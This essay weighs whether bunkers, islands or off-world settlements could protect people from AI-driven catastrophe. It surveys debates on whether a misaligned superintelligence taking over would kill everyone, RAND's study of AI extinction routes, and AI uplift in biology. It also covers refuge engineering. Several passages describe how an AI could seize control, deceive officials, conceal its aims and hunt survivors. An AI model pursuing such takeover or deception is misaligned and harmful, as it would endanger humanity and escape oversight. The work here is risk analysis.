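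### An AI that is indifferent and transforms the planet

An indifferent AI wouldn't look for anyone. It could still kill everyone through what it did to the Earth.

Soares points out that living things contain energy an AI could use, and that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the sun to collect all its light. AISafety.info contrasts this with familiar disasters. A nuclear explosion has a blast radius and antibodies limit a pandemic, but a technological civilization under an AI's control could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. It might cover the land with data centres and power plants, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

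Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, thinks a ruined climate is a more plausible cause of death than an enclosed sun. A rough calculation shows how quickly it could happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry began at the human level, doubled every year and ran on nuclear power. Its waste heat would overtake the sunlight in about 13 years. Doubling the heat that the Earth has to shed would raise the average temperature by roughly 50°C. (The yearly doubling is an assumption, and an AI might prefer to build in space.)

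Turchin and Green imagined a submarine waiting in deep water for heat of about this severity to pass, but here the heat would not pass. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* recommends a good boat, or land without valuable ores, because an AI looking for raw materials would have little reason to start there. That might help against mining, but Greenblatt mentions that industrial growth could boil the oceans as a side effect.

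The owner of a bunker would have a stock of food, a limited supply of spare parts and no habitable surface to return to. A. Nobody describes the billionaire in the bunker as simply the last human to die, which fits this case well. The refuge would change the outcome only if the AI stopped partway. The AI might eventually find a better source of materials than the Earth, as the hopeful essay suggests, but the people underground would have no influence over that.

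### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the best-known statement of the view that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" but don't claim certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

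Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, where others say 99%. His argument is mostly about how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by a month or so, which would lose it something like a billionth to a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they don't believe in. If sparing people takes so little, even a very slight preference for doing so could be enough. He sees no model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI will lack this preference.

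Soares answered that getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that people who love nature might still want to remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

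Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the AIs had full power and no motive to keep people alive. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, either because they cared a little about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would offer them something in return for sparing humans. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, rival AIs might be racing one another to build industry, or the AI might, like many human organisations, never get around to very low priorities, even those that would take very few resources. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that small motives would save people.

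After adjusting for factors such as AIs that care a lot and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction. AIs that actively want people dead and killing during the takeover each add about 4%, and he rounds the total to 25%. If extinction doesn't happen, he still expects around 35% of people to die. Across both cases, about half of everyone alive would die on average.

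One commenter accepted his reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care at all at no more than 10–15%. If 15% replaces 85% in the calculation, the chance that small motives save people falls from about 70% to 12%. The two camps disagree mainly about this number, and neither has a way to measure it.

Levin rejects the middle of the range. In his view an AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He gives a 29% chance that people go extinct or that a tiny number live on in "zoo-like conditions", an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. These figures don't assume a takeover. Supposing one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. (That fits if takeovers make up the first two groups and kill about half the people, on average, in the 8% group.)

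One of his arguments is that outcomes between everyone surviving and everyone dying are unlikely, as in airliner crashes, where roughly half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board. This is a loose comparison, because the physics of a crash has little to do with an AI's aims. A better argument is that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, which would give the AI a new reason to kill them. Christiano's reply to a similar argument was that a very powerful AI could protect itself from humans with a trivial share of its resources, so resistance might pose no threat to it.

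*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gathers past events that an AI takeover might resemble. In its estimates, AI's expected degree of control over the world is far greater than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls this a rough, non-academic exercise that needs many subjective judgements. It gives some support to treating takeover and extinction separately, though no past event involved a superintelligence.

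Refuges seem to add little protection on either side of this dispute. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI in control would kill people in bunkers too, and if Christiano and Greenblatt are right, it would often leave many people outside bunkers alive.

### An AI that spares people for its own reasons

Greenblatt describes an AI that cares so little about humans that it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere, but keeps some people alive in a shelter. The shelter would belong to the AI, and its design would not draw on human research into refuges. People who had spent years preparing a bunker would be no more likely than anyone else to get a place in it.

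An AI might also keep people alive because they are useful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* compares this to how humans treat bees. People could probably wipe out bees if they thought it worth the trouble, but they have good reason to protect them as pollinators. The comparison holds as long as people have no easier way to get what bees provide. Soares uses horses to make the opposite point. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. Once an AI could make better workers or trading partners than humans, it would no longer have this reason to keep people alive.

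If the AI spared people, for whatever reason, they would survive because of its decision rather than because of the refuge. Hiding could even be a disadvantage if the AI protected the people it knew about and overlooked a concealed group when it reshaped the landscape.

A refuge could still matter in one narrow case, where an AI kills everyone it can reach during the takeover because that is the safest way to win, but has no reason to keep killing once it is secure. Anyone who had stayed hidden could then come out. By Greenblatt's figures, this could happen in about 4% of takeovers, those in which the fighting would otherwise cause extinction. The refuge would also have to escape a campaign thorough enough to kill everyone else, and the AI would have to tolerate the survivors.

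A family might still have a good reason to own a shelter. If a takeover killed a third of humanity, sealed air and stored food could keep that family alive, though humanity would survive with or without the shelter.

But people who survived under these conditions would be permanently disempowered. They could not defend themselves and would have little to offer in a negotiation. If Soares is right about what an AI would fear, the AI would also prevent them from building another AI, the only thing that might change their position. The first AI would decide where they lived, how many of them there were and what they could make, and it could change its mind.

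Yudkowsky and Soares describe several forms this might take. An AI could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could let people change, but steer the changes towards its own preferences. It could put digitized minds in a simulation, where the first to master the system would rule the others until the stars die. They offer these as illustrations and expect something stranger, if anyone survives.

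Even if a kinder AI let people live well, they could never grow to match the AIs if they were confined to a sliver of the universe's resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains that a given amount of matter and energy allows only so much computation, so the AIs that held the rest would always be capable of more.

Soares says that he thinks mostly about making the future of the whole universe wonderful, so he has spent little time on whether humans might keep a small corner of it. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Someone with those priorities would consider a peaceful life under an AI much better than extinction, while Soares would still think most of what was worth saving had been lost.

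### An AI that cannot run without people

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people now provide. An AI that destroyed human society before it had robots to replace the workers would cut off its own supply. Its machines might run for weeks or years on what remained, but would then stop.

This is the only kind of takeover in which refuges have a clear role, because it is the only one in which the danger ends. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, a refuge that has to stay hidden for five years has a 77% chance of doing so. Its occupants could then come out into a damaged world where the threat has passed, much as they would after a plague.

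*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the Marine Corps University's website, describes a scenario of this type. In 2030, the American and Chinese military AIs fight and within hours destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving people with roughly seventeenth-century technology. The war does not harm anyone directly, so a sealed refuge would serve no purpose on the first day. But the world in the 1600s fed only about half a billion people. Most of today's eight billion would face famine, and tools and manuals that work without electricity would be more useful than concrete shelters.

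A superintelligence seems unlikely to make this mistake, because anything far more capable than people would presumably notice that it depended on them and wait until it had its own factories. The mistake is more plausible for a weaker AI that acts too soon, for rival AIs that attack each other in haste, or for the kind of irrational system that worries Levin. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would have a harder time winning without mass killing. The AIs most likely to drive people into refuges may therefore also be the least able to keep searching for survivors afterwards.

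That is encouraging only if the AI fails. A weak AI that won and kept enough power stations and chip factories running could become a strong one while the people in the refuge were still living on their stored supplies.

If an AI broke down, Beckstead's bet would still require that nobody outside the refuge could recover, but a failed takeover might leave tens of millions of people alive.

### Mars and the Moon

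Settlements on other planets would be the most remote refuges, and Elon Musk has long presented a colony on Mars as insurance against disasters on Earth. Gizmodo retells a *New York Times* account of a conversation he had with Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, after the two met in 2012. Hassabis told him the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars. Musk reportedly had no reply, and soon afterwards invested heavily in DeepMind.

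Distance protects people very well from a virus, but much less from an AI that can build spacecraft. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, calls the risk from misaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets, so that if it strikes one it will probably strike them all. *Could humanity be saved by sending people to other planets?* argues that a Mars settlement would save humanity only if the AI left Mars alone but not Australia. The paper considers such cases extremely unlikely, and adds that a young Martian civilization would be fragile.

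*Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes Ord's view. It argues that a misaligned AI sent by radio would need someone to receive it, and that some settlers, having left Earth to escape its dangers, might refuse all contact. In its example of ten settlements around the solar system, some ban outside contact and enforce the ban, perhaps with superintelligent AIs of their own. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance, and the defenders could see it coming.

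A refuge in space is vulnerable because an AI could send machines there as well as messages. A commenter noted that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that sending an automated killer probe is far easier than sending a colony. The Moon is only a few days away. The same commenter asked why an AI would kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island. Any good reason, such as wanting all available matter for computing, would also apply to an outpost on Pluto. If there is no good reason, the islanders are safe where they are. A settlement that depended on its own superintelligence for protection would have to solve the alignment problem that people on Earth had failed to solve.

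David Thorstad, writing as a sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion. According to an EA Forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks spreading to other planets would reduce some risks, but probably not those from misaligned AI or bioterrorism, which are among the most worrying. That weakens the hope that settling space would end the "time of perils", the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but can't yet reliably prevent this.

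A Mars colony could outlast an AI that broke down along with human society, provided the colony no longer needed supplies from Earth. A bunker or an island could do the same. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, observes that refuges on Earth would be cheap compared with settling a remote, inhospitable planet.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, which involves no attack to hide from. The handover alone doesn't make the loss of influence permanent, because people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when none of these offers a realistic way to regain influence. For example, a company that lets an AI set its prices can return to human managers while it still has some. After a generation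 in which nobody has learned the work, the company may still have the right to overrule the system but no practical ability to do so.

Communities that avoided AI could keep some old skills, such as farming, teaching and settling disputes without it, and in principle they could pass these on to others. This is the most a refuge can contribute here, and it would matter only while the wider society could still change course. Otherwise, a village that ran its own affairs would still have no say over the law, the climate or the use of the land around it.

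A community that opted out of an AI-run economy would stay independent only as long as the surrounding system tolerated it. Uncontacted peoples live in this position now. India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, and that policy protects the islanders more reliably than their bows and arrows. Elsewhere, the miners and road builders closing in on such groups mostly want the land and what is under it, and can destroy the groups without wishing them harm. An AI-run economy that kept growing would put the same pressure on the community, whose survival would depend on rules it had no part in making.

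## Which lesser AI-driven disasters could leave survivors?

AI could contribute to disasters that nobody controls, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a long blackout, and most of those would leave people alive. Whether a refuge matters then depends on how many people survive and what they have left to work with. A refuge can do little against a superintelligence that already controls the planet.

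### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from this hypothesis because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

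The team deliberately limited the study to human extinction, so it did not cover a collapse that killed most of humanity. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried, not whether it would try. They were also sceptical of using forecasts to guide policy. These forecasts often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0% and 10%.

Vermeer's team examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential, starting with nuclear war. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

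Disease was a more serious candidate. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as saying that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

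The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable land near the poles, even if AI sped it up. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

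The hypothesis is hard to refute because it contains the word "conclusively", so a scenario that the researchers cannot rule out doesn't count against it. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI could never kill everyone, but better evidence that killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its objective. It would need control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would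 fail if any of the four were missing, though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

Whether AI can run without people matters most to anyone in a refuge, because if it can't, they only have to outlast it. In the pandemic scenario, according to The Sociable, the team thought the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

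### Objections to the study

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate, which are all known dangers. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something others fear, and the study has no scenario based on a weapon that hasn't been invented yet.

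A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The request is reasonable, but nobody can describe a concrete strategy that depends on technology that doesn't exist. The objection that RAND may have missed something is strongest for a superintelligence, which might invent something entirely new. A terrorist with a chatbot, or a weaker AI acting too soon, would be much more likely to use means that people already understand, so the study's limits matter less in those cases.

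The Observatory also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The Observatory wrote that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. One commenter thought this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study extinction. The point about control still holds, and it weakens the case for refuges, because people would have little reason to enter one during a takeover with few deaths.

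RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) presents Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux's model of the gradual loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Boudreaux warns that the change could feel like a convenience.

A third weakness is that the study gives little space to combined attacks. It acknowledges that a capable attacker might use several methods, and that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed it. Suppose a plague left one person in 100 alive and a war then killed 99% of the survivors. About 820,000 people would remain, as many as after a single disaster that killed 99.99%. A third disaster that killed 99% of those people would leave about 8,200.

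This multiplication probably underestimates the number of survivors, because it assumes that each disaster strikes the survivors of the last one at random. People on remote islands would be likely to escape both the plague and the warheads. But the RAND team warned that a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, even a natural one. A well-stocked refuge might leave its occupants in better shape after the first disaster than the people outside, a benefit that Beckstead's analysis could not include because it considered disasters one at a time. However, survivors gathered in one place are an easier target than the same people scattered across a continent.

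### An engineered pandemic

Vermeer points out that a pathogen with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his figure assumes that everyone catches the disease. More generally, the number of survivors is *N* × (1 − *r* × *k*), where *N* is the world's population (8.2 billion), *r* is the share of people the disease reaches and *k* is the share of infected people it kills.

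| Share of people infected | Kills 99% of them | Kills 99.99% of them | Kills all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82 million | 820,000 | none |
| 99.9% | 90 million | 9 million | 8.2 million |
| 99% | 163 million | 83 million | 82 million |

If 1% of people avoid infection, raising a pathogen's lethality from 99.99% to 100% reduces the number of survivors by only about 1%. Extinction therefore depends on infecting almost everyone, which is why RAND's researchers saw self-isolating communities as the main obstacle to extinction in the pandemic scenario.

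Whether the world needs purpose-built refuges depends on how many other places would isolate themselves in time. Vermeer assumes that some communities would "inevitably" do so. Several Pacific island nations did this with Covid-19 and kept it from spreading locally until 2022, but they had warning because doctors elsewhere had identified the disease before it arrived. A pathogen that spread undetected for weeks might reach an island before anyone thought to close the port.

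*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus that caused a global pandemic, and governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. They were thinking about American national security, but early warning would also turn ordinary islands and villages into refuges. A purpose-built shelter would matter much more without warning, provided that people were already living inside, because with several weeks' notice it would be one of thousands of protected places.

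A pandemic would leave buildings, machines, farms and libraries intact, but few people who knew how to run them. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, and a town of 5,000 would probably have none. Most survivors would have lost everyone they knew. For them, a refuge could be the gathering place that Jebari had in mind.

After an AI-driven pandemic, a refuge would have to protect its occupants from the disease before it could help the survivors outside. Some of those survivors would have recovered from the disease or have natural resistance to it, but the people inside would never have been exposed. If the pathogen persisted in the survivors, in animals or in the soil, the refuge might be unable to open its doors to the people it was supposed to help.

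### How much AI now helps with biology

The best direct test of whether AI would help a beginner produce a virus is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Roughly half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks they worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

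Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. However, about 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

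Hong and colleagues expected many more people to finish. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from 2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not test people who already had training.

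Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts in November 2026 and found that the models had also held novices back by often giving wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use. The models of 2026 give more accurate advice, so this obstacle may be disappearing. Better advice does not guarantee that more novices would finish, since they would still have to do the work by hand.

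AI already helps far more with the parts of biology that people can do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. It also reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on several tasks in laboratory design and automation, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live disease-causing virus. Two earlier tests, by OpenAI and RAND, found no significant benefit from AI for people planning biological attacks.

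AI can also help create new viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Viruses of this kind infect bacteria, not people. Designing a virus that spreads well among humans would be a different problem, as would testing it.

Developers have started to restrict some of these abilities. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. OpenAI tests its models on biology before release, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the newer evaluations. In one, the model had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on three harmless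 organisms. This measures how well an AI can plan and run simulated experiments, but leaves out the physical difficulties that stopped most of Hong's participants.

Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons in August 2026, told Axios that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." Her report argues that preparing for an outbreak can also deter an attack, because an attacker gains less from a disease that a country can contain. According to Hindustan Times, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic.

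Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is still no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. According to the article, the nearer danger is that AI makes each step easier for people who already mean harm.

These findings suggest that an engineered outbreak is more likely than it was a few years ago, but how much more likely is unclear. They are much weaker evidence about the sole-survivor case. That would require a virus that infects almost everyone alive and kills almost everyone it infects, and none of the experiments tests whether an attacker could make one.

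### Nuclear war during an AI race

RAND's team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give an AI system a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make them, by shaping what they believe about an enemy or by feeding them false technical data. It could also gain access to weapon systems without permission. The Existential Risk Observatory emphasises in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the full report treats deception and unauthorised access as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because one nuclear winter would be unlikely to kill everyone.

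A race to build advanced AI could also cause a war even if no AI system went wrong. If a government believed that a rival was about to gain a permanent military advantage, it might attack while it still could, or threaten to. The rival might then put its forces on alert. In the RAND exercises, participants' policy recommendations depended partly on where they thought the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay.

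A nuclear war would leave far more people alive than a refuge could hold, even if the worst estimates of nuclear winter were right. Many would be in countries that were not bombed, with their universities, ports and local governments still working. Their main problem would be a food shortage, made worse by the loss of trade in fertiliser and fuel.

In the first weeks after a nuclear attack, a basement would provide much of the protection of a refuge. The radiation from fresh fallout drops to about a tenth of its initial level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. Thick walls and two weeks of water and food could therefore greatly help a family some distance from the explosions. A bunker with years of food would help its occupants more than a basement only during the famine that followed.

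The comparison is different for RAND's combined attack. If a lethal disease and a nuclear war struck together, the war might destroy the hospitals and laboratories that would have tracked the disease, and force people who had isolated themselves to leave in search of food. A refuge with clean air and its own supplies would protect its people from both the disease and the war. Beckstead's doubts about a single nuclear war do not settle this case, but nobody has shown that a combined attack is likely.

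### Loss of power and networks

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same AI models, infrastructure or decision systems. An error in one model could then affect otherwise unconnected banks, hospitals and electricity companies. Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Engineers repaired most of the damage within days.

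Deliberate attacks on electricity grids have also been limited so far. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. In both cases, repair crews had working equipment, communications and outside help. In a worldwide failure that lasted for months, they might have none of these.

A blackout could pass its first day without killing anyone, but water pumps, sewage plants, refrigerators, card payments and petrol pumps would stop. A city's shops hold only a few days' food. If the power came back within a week, the blackout would be an expensive emergency with some deaths, but if it stayed off for months, cities would face hunger and waterborne disease. The longest outages would also damage farming, because making synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which helps feed roughly half of humanity, takes a lot of energy.

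Restarting the power grid could be difficult even if most of it were undamaged. Power stations need fuel and communications, which themselves need electricity. Makers of large transformers often take a year or more to deliver one, and their factories depend on the grid too. Operators who had relied on AI to balance supply and demand might no longer know how to do it themselves.

Extinction by this route is very unlikely. Around 700 million people have no electricity at home today, and many of them grow much of their own food. They would suffer from the loss of trade and medicine, but they already know how to live without the grid. Even if half of humanity died, about 4 billion people would be left.

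As in the imagined war between military AIs, a sealed refuge adds almost nothing here, but recovery measures could add a lot. Spare parts, hand pumps, fertiliser stocks and printed instructions for restarting a grid could shorten the outage, and each month saved might prevent a great many deaths. These supplies would have to be kept where people live and work, because an electrical engineer in Lagos without a working telephone could make little use of manuals stored in a distant bunker.

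Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the institutions meant to prevent a disaster may also be the ones that organise the recovery, so a failure severe enough to disable them would remove both kinds of protection. Paper copies and mechanical tools avoid that problem because they work without the network they are meant to restore.

The evidence on this danger has a similar gap to the evidence on disease. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that support for one step in a path to catastrophe does not support the whole path. An AI that could break into an electricity company's computers would have achieved one step. To cause a collapse, it would have to disable many different systems in many countries and keep them disabled while engineers, some of whom could switch to manual control, tried to repair them.

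### A failed or halted takeover

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into steps, includes one speaker's argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself without human infrastructure. If that infrastructure then collapsed, the AI would stop working and some people would survive, unless the AI had waited to act until it had robots.

The RAND team thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to carry out the disease scenario. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI could hire people or persuade them to help. That would get an attack started, but an AI that depended on human helpers for maintenance could not kill the last of them until it had built replacements.

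The damage from a failed takeover would depend on how the AI had fought. If it had released a disease, a refuge would be useful for the same reasons as in any engineered pandemic. If it had only seized computer systems, almost everyone might still be alive. People might also cause much of the damage themselves. To stop an AI that had copied itself across the world's networks, governments might have to shut down data centres, communications and perhaps parts of the grid. Stopping the AI this way could cause a blackout, and its length would matter more than the number of people in bunkers.

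People who survived a failed AI takeover in a refuge would have to decide when it was safe to leave. After a plague, they could test the air, the water and the first few people they met. After a takeover attempt, they might hear a familiar voice on the radio saying the war was over, and have no good way of knowing who had sent the message. They might run out of food if they waited until they were certain, or encounter the AI they had been hiding from if they trusted the message.

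## What does a working refuge need?

People might have to stay in a refuge for months or years to outlast a pandemic or a failed takeover. Most bunkers can't support that, because armies, governments and homeowners usually build them for the hours or weeks when a storm, a bombardment or fresh fallout is at its worst, and expect outside help afterwards. People without that help have to do far more for themselves, including growing or storing food, repairing machines and settling their own disputes.

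### Requirements that conflict

Baum and colleagues listed the qualities that would make a refuge succeed. Isolation keeps out the disaster and its aftermath. Secrecy protects the people inside from survivors who might come looking for food. Self-sufficiency lets the refuge stay shut, since any delivery could bring in an infection or reveal the location. Having people inside at all times protects against disasters that come without warning. Baum and colleagues also wanted a refuge to be easy to reach and pleasant to live in, with a way to monitor the outside world and enough people to found a new population.

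These qualities conflict with one another. A refuge that many people can find in an emergency is not secret. The families and doctors of permanent residents may know roughly where a refuge is, and if its staff changes, so may former residents. Growing food in sunlight takes little energy and freshens the air, but it needs greenhouses at the surface, where the danger is.

Keeping people inside is also expensive. If 100 residents each earned $100,000 a year, wages would come to $300 million over 30 years. That is comparable to the cost of the building, which *Bioweapons shelter project launch*, a 2022 EA Forum post, put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Crews could take turns so that nobody had to give up normal life, but the refuge would then have to open at every change of shift. Newcomers would first have to spend weeks in a separate quarantine area, in case they carried an infection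 that had not yet made them ill.

The best compromise depends on the disaster. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, distinguish "closed" refuges, which allow no contact with other regions, from "open" ones, which allow some. A closed refuge gives the best protection against a pathogen, but its people can't trade with other regions or help survivors there. Baum and Adams therefore think the best refuge in a pandemic may be an ordinary inhabited region with a well-guarded border. Secrecy would matter less there than in a refuge hiding from armed survivors or a hostile AI.

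### Heat and food underground

Deep rock blocks radiation well, but it also holds in heat. In the long run, the heat that flows from a round chamber into the surrounding rock is

*4π × conductivity of the rock × radius of the chamber × temperature difference*

If the rock conducts 3 watts per metre per degree, a chamber 20 metres across and kept 20°C warmer than the distant rock would lose about 7.5 kilowatts of heat in the long run. A hundred people give off 10 kilowatts of body heat, so they alone would eventually overheat the chamber. Eos' *Underground heat could be a problem or a perk for Chicago buildings* describes a milder version of this under cities, where basements, car parks and subway tunnels warm the ground around them, sometimes enough to deform the soil.

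Baum and colleagues suggest running pipes through the rock to spread the heat over a larger volume, or building near running groundwater or in ice. Removing 100 kilowatts would require warming only about 2.4 litres of water a second by 10°C. The same heat would melt about 26 tonnes of ice a day. The warm water or meltwater would have to drain somewhere, and a spring that suddenly runs warm could reveal the refuge's location.

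The source of food has the largest effect on how much heat a refuge must remove. Stored food adds no heat beyond what people's bodies release. At about half a kilogram of dry food a day each, a hundred people would eat 19 tonnes a year. They would need about 1,150 tonnes to wait out the 60 years of lethal radiation that Jebari estimated for a cobalt bomb. This would fill more than a third of the 20-metre chamber, and much of it would probably spoil before they could eat it.

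For a stay that long, the refuge would have to make its own food. García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues describe a way to do this without plants or sunlight in *Chemical synthesis of food from CO2 for space missions and food resilience* (2021). Electricity turns carbon dioxide from people's breath into formic acid, then formaldehyde, then a simple sugar and finally glycerol, a sweet liquid that the food industry already uses. They estimate that the process could turn 10–21% of the electricity into food energy. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so the process would use 480 to 1,000 watts per person, or roughly 50 to 100 kilowatts for a hundred people. All of that power ends up as heat, at seven to thirteen times the rate the rock around the chamber could absorb.

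Other food systems could be better. García Martínez and colleagues compared the launch mass of several systems, including their power supply and cooling, for a three-year Mars mission with a crew of five. Algae grown under lamps needed about 65 tonnes, packaged food 35, chemical synthesis between 10 and 30, and bacteria that live on hydrogen 11. The researchers recommend the bacteria over synthesis. Launch mass doesn't matter for a bunker on Earth, so stored food is simpler for a stay of a few years.

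Chemical synthesis of food also has gaps that matter over decades. Glycerol could safely provide about 70% of an average person's calories, but it contains no protein or vitamins. García Martínez and colleagues knew of no industrial or pilot plant that made food from carbon dioxide without living things when they wrote, although one company claimed to have done it.

### Matching the refuge to the disaster

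The main kinds of refuge differ by several orders of magnitude in size and cost.

| Kind of refuge | Disaster it suits best | How long it lasts | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
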